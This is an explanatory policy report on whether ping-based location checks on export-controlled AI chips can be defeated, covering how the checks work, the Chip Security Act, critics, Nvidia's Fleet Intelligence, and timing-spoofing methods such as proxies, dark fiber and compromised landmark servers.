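# Can location checks on AI chips be defeated?

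## How a chip's location is checked by timing its replies

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. Sellers need a license to ship them to certain countries, most notably China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules. Its hardest problem is diversion, in which a controlled chip goes to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow.

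Location verification means any method that lets an outside party check where a chip is without relying on its owner's word. An inspector can do this by hand, by reading serial numbers in a data center. Most of the current debate is about an automated method, ping-based location verification (also called delay-based or latency-based), which times a chip's authenticated replies to servers at known places. Congress is close to passing a law that could make such checks a condition of export, so it matters whether a determined owner can fool them.

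### Where BIS loses the trail

Some buyers get their chips directly from designers such as Nvidia, while others buy from server builders or from distributors who supply a scattered network of small resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how little of this BIS can track. The agency has license applications and export filings, which show how much a customer has received over time but not what is in the customer's building today. Its general record-keeping rules don't require buyers to keep inventory logs. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods.

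BIS can send inspectors, but it has few of them, and they can be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the men allegedly set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

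Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That remark does not show how much smuggling occurs.

### Why not GPS, or an internet address?

If each chip reported its own position using GPS, as a phone does, its owner could make it report a false one, because the owner controls everything around the chip, including the signals that reach it. The regulator would have no way of knowing. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explains that civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, so a receiver cannot tell a satellite from a transmitter that imitates one. One research team built a working demonstration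 of this deception for about $200, and another steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong.

Better receivers exist, but they typically need several antennas or other hardware that is unlikely to fit on a cutting-edge chip. The encrypted satellite signals belong to the military, and GPS works badly indoors, where data centers keep their chips.

An internet address is no stronger as evidence. It shows where a connection appears to join the public network, and an owner can route the connection through a machine in another country, as millions of people do with ordinary privacy software. IAPS cites a demonstrated attack on this general kind of location evidence that cost less than $120. Both methods are fine for an owner who isn't trying to cheat, and they are far more precise than timing, which places a device within about 10 km at best and about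 1,000 km at worst. IAPS accepts the loss of precision because timing is harder to fake and because export control mostly depends on which country the chip is in.

### From challenge to distance bound

A ping-based check needs an attestation key in the chip and a set of landmark servers. The key is a secret stored in the chip's hardware and used to sign statements, called attestations, about the chip's identity and state. Landmark servers are trusted machines at known places that challenge chips and time the replies. IAPS thinks the security modules already in Nvidia's and AMD's chips could probably do the chip's part of the check after a firmware update.

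1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, typically a fresh random number, and starts its clock. Since nobody could have known the number in advance, nobody could have prepared the answer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its attestation key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops its clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from something holding that chip's key. (Whether that must be the chip itself depends on how well the hardware guards the key.)
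4. The elapsed time is the round-trip time. From it the server works out the distance bound, the farthest away that the replying device can be.

The chip's own clock plays no part in this version, which is an advantage, since the owner might tamper with it. The arithmetic is a single line:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels the distance twice. The round-trip time also includes any time the chip spends computing its signature and any detours the signal takes, so the calculated maximum distance may be larger than necessary but is never too small.

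Converting the round-trip time into a distance bound requires choosing a signal speed. Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to the bound. Light in a vacuum covers about 300,000 km per second, and no signal can travel faster. Using the vacuum speed avoids assuming that the signal traveled through fiber, but it gives less useful circles, with radii 50% larger.

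Some systems combine the delays to several landmark servers to estimate where the device is. These estimates depend on how delay normally relates to distance on the internet, so an owner who disturbs that relationship can shift the result. A distance bound assumes only a maximum signal speed. IAPS treats estimating a location and bounding a distance as separate problems. It recommends the bound for catching smugglers, where the regulator only has to establish that the chip is outside a forbidden country.

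### Osaka, Tokyo and Shanghai

IAPS illustrates the bound with measured ping times between real data centers. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in central Tokyo. The nearest landmark server, for the sake of the example, is in Osaka. The average one-way time between the two cities is 4.665 milliseconds (a round trip of 9.33), and at fiber speed this gives

4.665 ms × 200 km/ms = 933 km.

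A circle with a radius of 933 km around Osaka does not reach China, but it does include part of North Korea. IAPS acknowledges this in a footnote and sets it aside, arguing that North Korea is so poorly connected that a chip there could hardly reply to Osaka in under five milliseconds.

In the second case, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The average one-way time to Osaka is now 24.24 milliseconds, and the bound on the chip's distance grows to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius covers Japan, both Koreas and most of China, so the regulator learns almost nothing about where the chip is.

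So a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow reply could come from a smuggled chip or from one in the right place with a bad connection. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, a distance that light in a straight fiber would cover in roughly seven milliseconds. The other seventeen milliseconds came from detours, equipment and queues. The route that internet traffic takes depends more on commercial arrangements between networks than on geography. IAPS reports that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averages about 356 milliseconds, slightly more than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away.

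The same asymmetry limits cheating. Delaying a reply only enlarges the circle, which doesn't help an owner who has to prove that a chip is close to a permitted place. To pass, a chip in Shanghai would need a reply that reached Osaka faster than its distance should allow. Because the bound holds for each exchange separately, a landmark server can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, so brief congestion need not count against an honest owner.

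The choice of speed matters more than the example suggests. At the vacuum speed, the Tokyo chip's 4.665 milliseconds give a bound of about 1,400 km, which just includes Shanghai. The check no longer rules out China, even though the chip has not moved and its owner has done nothing wrong. This is a failed confirmation, in which a chip in a permitted place replies too slowly to prove that it is there. IAPS expected these to be common at the vacuum speed, perhaps in more than half of cases.

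Putting landmark servers closer to the chips solves this problem. A place is covered if the distance bound that a chip there can achieve is smaller than the distance to the nearest restricted territory. This is easy in most of the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, where a few servers per region would be enough, but harder near a border. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a server in Gdansk would need to measure a round trip of under one millisecond, assuming signals travel at fiber speed, to rule out Kaliningrad. IAPS thought that several dozen servers at most would cover the world, and estimated that the whole system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years.

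### Who would try to cheat

Whether a check is good enough depends on who is trying to beat it. IAPS sorts adversaries by what they will spend and how much they fear discovery, using a classification from Aarne, Fist and Withers.

A minimally adversarial owner spends little on cheating and badly wants to avoid being caught. IAPS gives American technology companies as the example, and thinks even GPS might be enough for them because the threat of punishment is the main deterrent. A covertly adversarial owner will spend substantial sums but still needs to hide the cheating. Examples are international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments. A check on these owners has to be secure as well as accurate. An openly adversarial owner, such as a hostile state or its intelligence service, will spend very large sums and does not care who finds out. IAPS says this last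 case calls for provably secure software or hardware, and it does not think ping-based checks meet that standard.

A single smuggled chip can involve more than one of these groups. The reseller in Singapore or Tokyo who signs the paperwork belongs in the covert group because they have a business to lose. The laboratory that ends up with the chip may be beyond the reach of American law and indifferent to exposure. A check that only reveals a problem puts much more pressure on the reseller than on the laboratory, unless exposure also cuts off the supply of further chips.

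### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would settle the legal consequences of a slow reply. Its drafts have differed on how strictly to require location checks. An early version from the House Select Committee on China defined a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, and listed no methods. An August 2025 draft amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), would require a mechanism "that permits location verification" on each covered chip before export. Another draft from the House Rules Committee added an open-ended list of acceptable mechanisms that begins with periodic on-site audits. It would also benefit exporters by allowing the government to relax other controls and approve larger shipments to more countries if the mechanisms help to detect smuggling.

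The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version is less specific about the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a critical post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them, as far as practicable. Commerce would need to choose only one of about four options, which include ping-based location verification and periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination, so the Act could take full effect without any chip having to answer a ping.

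The text sets some limits. An owner's word alone would hardly count as reliable verification. The first requirements may use only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, which excludes hardware not yet built. Stronger mechanisms would wait for an official assessment due two years after enactment. Commerce could then require them within the next two years, but would not have to. Rehman objects to these deadlines, several of which were shorter in the 2025 bill, and to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first.

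The reporting clause may be the most important one for ping-based checks. Within a year, Commerce would have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Evidence of tampering or spoofing would also have to be reported. This fits the logic of the distance bound, because a lack of proof is enough to trigger a report. However, BIS, which is already short of staff, would also receive reports of failed confirmations at honest data centers. The provisions that Rehman quotes attach no automatic penalty to a failed check, and they do not call for "region locking", an option IAPS discusses in which a chip shuts down or slows down when it cannot verify its location.

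*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) announced the bill's approval on March 26, 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The bill's supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on an effort to add three export-control measures to that defense bill.

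Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the bills to the defense bill, and that Scott's approval was the last they needed. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the negotiators appear to have kept the choice between pings and audits. As of December 4, the leaders had not released the final text, and the defense bill still needed its final votes and the president's signature.

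## What supporters, critics and Nvidia say about reliability

Supporters of the Chip Security Act do not claim that location checks would be impossible to beat. The bill's lead sponsors, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, conceded that "no tool is foolproof" in a letter asking for technical anti-diversion measures before the bill had passed. Supporters and critics disagree about how much an imperfect check is worth and how cheaply a smuggler could exploit its flaws.

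### Why supporters would accept an imperfect check

IAPS accepts that motivated and sophisticated owners could probably get around a ping-based check, but still thinks the check is worth having. It compares the check to email spam filters, which people keep using because they stop most crude, mass-produced spam, even though they miss some careful fakes. The comparison is a little generous, since missing a shipment that can contain thousands of chips does more harm than missing a spam message that wastes a few seconds.

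IAPS expects the check to hinder even the more determined owners. A shell company would have to keep its chips' false locations plausible at every check, and one mistake could expose it. A hostile government would have to build the deception, run it constantly and fix it when it broke. Its mistakes could also lead regulators to the smugglers who supply it. A central registry of where each chip belongs would make cheating even harder, because the smuggler would need chips registered close to where they are really running.

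It is less clear that fear of exposure deters the firms that do the smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, and someone then relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears, so it has no reputation to protect.

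A failed check would still alert BIS that the chips were missing, perhaps early enough to trace the people behind the shell company. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that location checks would therefore help the agency decide where to send its few investigators.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) also argues that a smuggler who wants to run a large data center has to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Grunewald says that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time, so this would be a real burden in the cases that matter most. But this argument holds only if cheating takes more effort as the number of chips grows. If one piece of equipment could deceive the landmark servers for a whole building, faking the location of 10,000 chips would take little more effort than faking the location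 of one.

The foundation acknowledges that checks built from software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be, but it prefers them for now because the hardware would need a lot more research. It cites a prototype as evidence that the software version is practical. The prototype located an Nvidia H100, the company's flagship AI chip at the time, and a small team of generalist engineers built it in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software.

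Supporters also say the check is cheap. IAPS bases its figure of under $1 million on arithmetic it calls "extremely tentative". Each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so fifty would cost at most $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run. Transformer reports a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

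Even the top of that range is less than 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027. So the claim that the servers are affordable is still sound, although the $1 million figure is probably wrong. Both estimates cover only servers, and BIS would also need staff to follow up failed confirmations.

Avellar and Grunewald give the method their top effectiveness rating, "High", which it shares with on-site inspections and with random return requests, in which an owner must send back a chip at short notice. Video inspections get only "Medium". The authors say that a mechanism can be valuable without being impossible to evade, as long as it makes evasion more expensive, so "High" should not be read as a claim that nobody could cheat. (The paper is also not independent support for IAPS, which employs Grunewald and published an earlier version.)

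They recommend a layered system. Pings would run continuously as a first line of detection, periodic video inspections would corroborate the results, and inspectors would visit in person when exports are high-risk or something looks wrong.

The paper also points out that pings reveal little about chips still in shipping or in a warehouse. This matters because, according to Transformer, smugglers typically divert chips in transit. A chip diverted before it is installed will never answer a ping from its approved location, and BIS would notice only if it knew when to expect the first reply.

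### What industry and other critics object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. In July 2025, the association, the technology trade group TechNet and others had asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of technical feasibility before it legislated. They warned that the requirements could cost too much and still fail to achieve their goals.

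"New" is fair, and Avellar and Grunewald also classify the method as novel. "Potentially infeasible" was easier to defend before the H100 prototype and before Nvidia released its own location tool. "Untested" is the most important criticism, because engineers have shown that they can time a chip's replies when its owner cooperates, but not whether the method works when the owner tries to cheat. A review of the kind the trade groups requested could test that, but it would also delay the law.

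Part of the feasibility dispute was about deadlines. The 2025 bill gave companies 180 days, and critics said that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that no redesign was necessary, because Nvidia's own documentation shows that the required key is already inside its processors. The March 2026 text has a longer deadline and is limited to techniques that are already feasible, which addresses much of the critics' complaint.

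Another objection is that an owner could route the pings through a proxy, a machine in a permitted country that passes messages on to a chip somewhere else. Proxies are less obviously useful against a timed check than against one based on internet addresses, because the extra leg takes time and the proxy cannot sign the reply itself without the chip's attestation key. A critic therefore has to show that the extra leg can be fast enough or that the key can be extracted from the chip.

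Critics also worry that the mechanism would create new security holes. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, the company published a statement explaining why it thinks kill switches and backdoors are a bad idea. Transformer interprets Nvidia's concern as being about trust, because overseas customers who suspect that American chips are being used to monitor them may buy from a competitor such as Huawei.

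CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids" such features. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A company could presumably still add one by choice.

The industry had some reason to be suspicious. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, had told Reuters that he was planning a bill to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. A ping-based check needs only the tracking, and it doesn't need access to the customer's data. Still, any new code on a chip may contain mistakes that an attacker could use, and no law can rule that out.

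Joseph Hoefer's criticism, in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, is the broadest. Hoefer thinks that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. A ping would show the same location whether a chip in Singapore was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

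This is a strong point about what location checks are for, but it does not show that anyone can fake a chip's location. In November 2026 BIS issued separate rules on remote access to chips in third countries, and Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, user and use as three things to verify by different means.

### CSET's qualified support

The most thorough assessment from outside the two camps is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote the report and judged each method by its verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

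CSET considered physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET disagrees on one point with Avellar and Grunewald, who give a "High" rating to return requests, which sound very much like mail-in inspections.

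The study compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to find. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario.

That ranking is robust, at least across the assumptions tested, but it doesn't measure how many smuggled chips pings would catch. Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. By one estimate, more than 450,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but Feldgoise stresses that such estimates have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators have uncovered. Feldgoise also thinks that added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is unknowable.

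CSET recommends letting companies choose any method that meets the four criteria at first. After a testing period, BIS could either mandate the best approach or leave the choice open. This would provide much of the testing that the industry association says is missing, but the requirement would already be in force.

The paper proposes that a single entity know where each chip belongs and report when it is somewhere else, even after several resales. BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties could do this. It recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer that ran them would be collecting evidence against its own customers.

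CSET cautiously favors ping-based verification. It expects pings, with physical inspections to investigate the leads, to help enforcement and impose costs on smugglers, at a price that is "feasible but non-trivial." It also warns that significant shortcomings limit the method's effectiveness and net value, and says these have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald want a similar system to CSET's, with pings first and inspectors afterwards, but the two groups differ in how much confidence they would put in the pings.

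### Nvidia's changing position

In May 2025, the month lawmakers introduced the Act, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Nvidia's fallback argument was that location checks are not foolproof. But the company had also acknowledged that its chips could already collect the data such a check would need.

Nvidia was developing a location tool. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had demonstrated it privately. Customers could choose to install the tool as a software update. It could indicate which country a chip was in by using time delay and the chip's confidential computing features, which protect data while the chip is working on it.

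Nvidia announced this tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The free service became generally available in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) described it as a way for data centers to see what their chips are doing, monitor their health and validate their integrity.

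Rep. Foster, a former particle physicist, says Nvidia was more forthcoming in private. He told MIT Technology Review that company representatives reacted to talk of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this." The interview was published on November 12, 2026, and is summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster added that the representatives "never put anything in writing," and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

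The account comes only from Foster's side of the conversation, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill. It is still plausible, because Nvidia had by then released a product that does part of what the bill would require, and independent experts had told Reuters that the tracking technology was readily available. If the account is accurate, it undercuts the claim that the requirement is infeasible. It does not show whether the safeguards would withstand an owner trying to cheat, and Foster does not report that Nvidia promised they would.

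On November 30, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia now describes Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of its products, and says the company will keep checking in person at customers' sites. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, adds that a new compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board.

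The customers Nvidia feared losing may be more tolerant than it expected. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin the company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips. This is only one company, and the executive spoke after the United States had tightened its rules for Malaysia.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence assesses location from communications latency and server telemetry, the operating data that machines report about themselves. Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 data-center chips. This is good evidence that location software can run at large scale without hindering paying customers, and it makes the description "potentially infeasible" hard to defend.

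The 100,000 figure counts installations and is poor evidence about cheating. The tool was optional when those chips came under monitoring, so their owners had chosen to install it and had little reason to fake their chips' locations. Measuring a detection rate would require a test in which someone tries to make a chip appear to be where it isn't.

Telemetry passes through servers that the owner controls, and the owner could shift the result more easily if Nvidia uses the delays to estimate a location instead of to set a distance bound. The new requirement applies to cloud companies, so a shell company that buys servers only to resell them may never fall under it. Nvidia also runs the service, which creates the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid.

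Three days after the announcement, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained in his opening statement of smuggling, third-country intermediaries and Chinese developers using American chips remotely, but did not mention location checks (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang admitted at the hearing that smugglers are obtaining Nvidia's chips, reversing the denial of May 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Neither statement is evidence that Fleet Intelligence can resist a dishonest owner.

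Nvidia now requires some of its customers to use location software. The technical disagreement has narrowed to whether an owner can fake the timing so that a distant chip seems close, and whether the reply comes from the right chip or from something else that holds its key.

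## Whether the timing of replies can be faked

Even if the attestation key stays inside the chip, so that only the real chip can sign a challenge, the owner still controls everything between the chip and the public internet. They can delay the replies, send them through another country or lease a faster line. A government might also break into the landmark servers. Whether any of this works depends largely on how the regulator uses the measured times.

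### Why a proxy doesn't bring a chip closer

The owner of a smuggled chip in Shanghai might put a proxy in Tokyo. A challenge from Osaka would reach the proxy quickly, but the proxy can't sign it, so it would have to forward the challenge to Shanghai, wait for the signature and send that back to Osaka. The route through Tokyo is over 2,000 km each way, compared with about 1,360 km for the direct route, so the proxy would make the distance bound larger. The proxy also can't prepare an answer early, because the challenge is random.

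In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues (2024) tested whether false locations could pass the location-checking system they were building for blockchain networks. They had eight machines in Europe and South America claim to be in the United States, first directly and then through commercial proxies in Virginia and Texas. Without a proxy, the timing allowed each machine to be at least 5,000 km from its claimed location, well over the system's limit of 1,000 or 1,500 km. With a proxy, that figure rose to over 9,000 km in the worst case. The sample is small, but the result follows from geometry, so a larger one would probably show the same thing.

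All of this depends on the signature, which ordinary pings lack. *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) showed that a dishonest machine can make these pings look faster as well as slower. Its remedies include unpredictable challenges and protected timestamps.

### Adding delay

Slowing a reply down is easy, and it can shift a location estimate.

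In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues measured how far a machine can shift its apparent location by delaying its replies. They recorded delays between 50 machines on PlanetLab, a research network, and simulated the attack on that data. Each machine was the target in turn, while the other 49 acted as landmark servers. Each target tried to appear at 50 false locations, mostly American universities, for a total of 2,500 attempts. The locating method used the usual relationship between delay and distance to draw a circle around each server, then took the center of the overlap as the target's estimated location. Added delay enlarges some of the circles, which moves that center.

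For false locations in North America, the estimated location was a median of 1,143 km from the one the adversary wanted, or 671 km if the adversary knew how the servers converted delay to distance. At that accuracy, an adversary can't choose which city a machine appears to be in but can often choose the country. Machines in Canada appeared to be in the United States 65% of the time, or 89% when the adversary knew the conversion.

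Adding delay also enlarges the area where the circles overlap, which makes the attack easier to detect. Gill and colleagues considered discarding every estimate with an area above 1 million square kilometers, roughly Texas and California combined. Under that rule, 36% of all attempts would have passed, as would 74% of attempts to shift the target's apparent location by less than 1,000 km. An adversary who knew how delay was converted to distance was more accurate but easier to detect, and the rule would have discarded 83% of those attempts.

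The adversary also couldn't make a machine outside the servers' region appear to be inside it. A machine in Europe would have needed shorter delays to every American server, but the adversary could only lengthen them. Gill and colleagues therefore advise putting the servers in the region that needs protecting. The servers would need to be in Japan to stop a chip in China from appearing to be there.

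Adding data about the route a message takes can make a location estimate easier to fake. The same researchers tested methods that combine this data with timing, against an adversary who runs a large network and can invent parts of the route. Every attempt to make a European machine appear to be in the United States succeeded, and the typical area of uncertainty shrank by about half instead of growing. A later IAPS proposal would use route data and internet name records to double-check suspicious timings. Such data can be a good reason to investigate a chip, but the regulator shouldn't use it to clear one if the owner could have faked it.

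Added delay can only prevent a distance bound from confirming a chip's location, as long as the regulator tests whether the circle of possible locations *excludes* the restricted country, not whether it includes the approved address. IAPS gives the example of a chip registered in Gdansk but running in Kaliningrad. Its owner could easily add enough delay for the circle to cover both cities, which would be consistent with the registration. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, so that a slow reply never counts as proof that the chip is outside Russia.

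### Private fiber and faster links

An owner would do better to speed up the replies. A private line can do this by avoiding most of the detours and queues of the public internet. Companies can lease dark fiber, which is unused optical cable already in the ground. IAPS estimates that one strand costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or about $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Gdansk and Kaliningrad. It adds that many likely adversaries probably already have access to some. Most published research assumes that adversaries have no such line, and IAPS found no calculations of how much time one would save.

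This is a serious problem for location estimates, but private fiber alone can't defeat a distance bound calculated at fiber speed. A leased line could cut the Shanghai chip's one-way time to Osaka from 24 milliseconds towards 6.8, the minimum for perfectly straight fiber, but not to the Tokyo chip's 4.665. At 6.8 milliseconds, the circle of possible locations around Osaka still reaches Shanghai.

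Radio and laser signals travel through air or space at close to the vacuum speed of light, which is faster than signals travel in fiber. A straight radio or laser link between Shanghai and Osaka would take just over 4.5 milliseconds one way. A regulator who assumed fiber speed would conclude that a chip in Shanghai was within about 910 km of Osaka, and therefore outside China.

This would be very hard to build. To match the Tokyo chip, the owner would have about a quarter of a millisecond to spare on the round trip to cover the equipment, any bend in the route and the time the chip takes to sign. Much of the route is open sea, and a satellite link would be longer than a straight line. IAPS doubts that the method is feasible, because the signal has to switch from fiber to radio or laser and back. It also suggests that route tracing and records from internet providers could reveal the unusual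 path. The owner would have more time, though, if a regulator accepted slower replies than the Tokyo chip's.

Calculating distances using the speed of light in a vacuum closes this loophole completely, but it also makes more confirmations fail, including the Tokyo chip's. IAPS warned that over half of honest checks might fail, but this is only a rough estimate because it came from informal experiments with real ping times.

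Sheng and colleagues made a more systematic measurement, using 450 servers in and around the United States to check honest machines. Calculations based on the speed of light in fiber placed only 67% of the machines within 1,000 km of their claimed locations. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would have placed even fewer within that range.

Calibrating each server raised the figure to 95%. The server times machines at known places and records the greatest distance found for each delay. It then uses this record, instead of the physical limit, to convert later delays into distances. But calibration brings back the problem of private fiber, because the record describes ordinary internet connections and a private line can be faster than any of them. IAPS quotes Gondree and Peterson, who studied how to locate data in the cloud, acknowledging that providers who rent dark fiber may undermine this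 kind of check.

So private fiber might defeat the check behind the 95% figure, and the check it can't defeat confirmed only 67%. The later IAPS proposal recommends calibration, arguing that attacks with dark fiber or satellite links would take significant resources and specialized knowledge, and would risk discovery. These obstacles may deter a shell company, but they are a much weaker guarantee than a physical limit.

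### Sites near and far from a border

If half of the honest chips fail along with the smuggled ones, BIS can't tell which failures deserve an inspector.

How often honest chips fail depends on geography. If the nearest restricted territory is 3,000 km from a landmark server, the server can accept any round trip under 20 milliseconds, even if it assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. A round trip between Osaka and Tokyo takes less than half that time, so honest chips in the same region as the server should usually pass despite this stricter assumption.

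Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China. To rule out Qingdao, a server in Seoul would need a reply within 6 milliseconds if signals travel at fiber speed, or within 4 if they travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. North Korea is far closer, so ruling it out would require a faster reply. For a server in Gdansk, the limit for ruling out Kaliningrad falls from 1 millisecond at fiber speed to about 0.67 at vacuum speed.

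Replies can be nearly that fast if a server is close by. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed a rented machine containing a B200, a recent Nvidia AI chip. The round trip to the nearest server took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the machine within 79 km of that server at the speed of light in fiber, or within about 120 km at its speed in a vacuum. A data center with a similar connection could pass the stricter check if it were a few hundred kilometers from a border, but not if it were in Gdansk.

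A machine with an older V100 chip was farther from its nearest usable server, and its bound was 298 km at fiber speed, or about 450 km at vacuum speed. This suggests that more servers would prevent many of the failures IAPS expected.

Earlier research suggests that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers. The later IAPS proposal would concentrate them near borders, especially between Taiwan and China and between the two Koreas. It suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo, at the most difficult sites. Owners would have to install antennas, but the regulator could then use the speed of light in a vacuum almost everywhere and treat the few remaining border sites separately.

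### Dishonest landmark servers

This section has so far assumed that replies come from the real landmark servers. If the chip measures its own position by timing replies from well-known servers, the easiest way to fake those replies is to impersonate the servers. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip security company, explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the owner of a private data center can imitate all of them. The chip would then calculate that it was a few milliseconds from a server that is actually on another continent.

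Best proposes authenticating the servers' messages so that the chip ignores fake servers. The chip would also need a clock that its owner can't tamper with. Both problems mostly disappear if the landmark server does the timing, because the regulator can ignore results from any machine it doesn't recognize. They would return if lawmakers wanted chips to shut themselves down outside permitted countries, since the chip might then have to judge its own location.

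Capturing a real server is harder but more powerful. IAPS reports a 2021 study in which Jiang and colleagues shifted a location estimate by about 700 km by manipulating a third of the servers. An error that large could place a chip on the wrong side of many borders. IAPS notes that servers inside China would make estimates more precise, but the Chinese military could physically reach them.

A distance bound is in one respect more vulnerable to a captured server than an estimate is. A single fast reply is enough to confirm a location, so one captured server in Tokyo could make a chip in Shanghai appear to be nearby by reporting a falsely short reply time. Uncompromised servers elsewhere would record slow replies, but a slow reply doesn't contradict the claim that the chip is in Tokyo. The regulator would need fast replies from several servers run by independent operators, so that no single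 break-in could fake a location.

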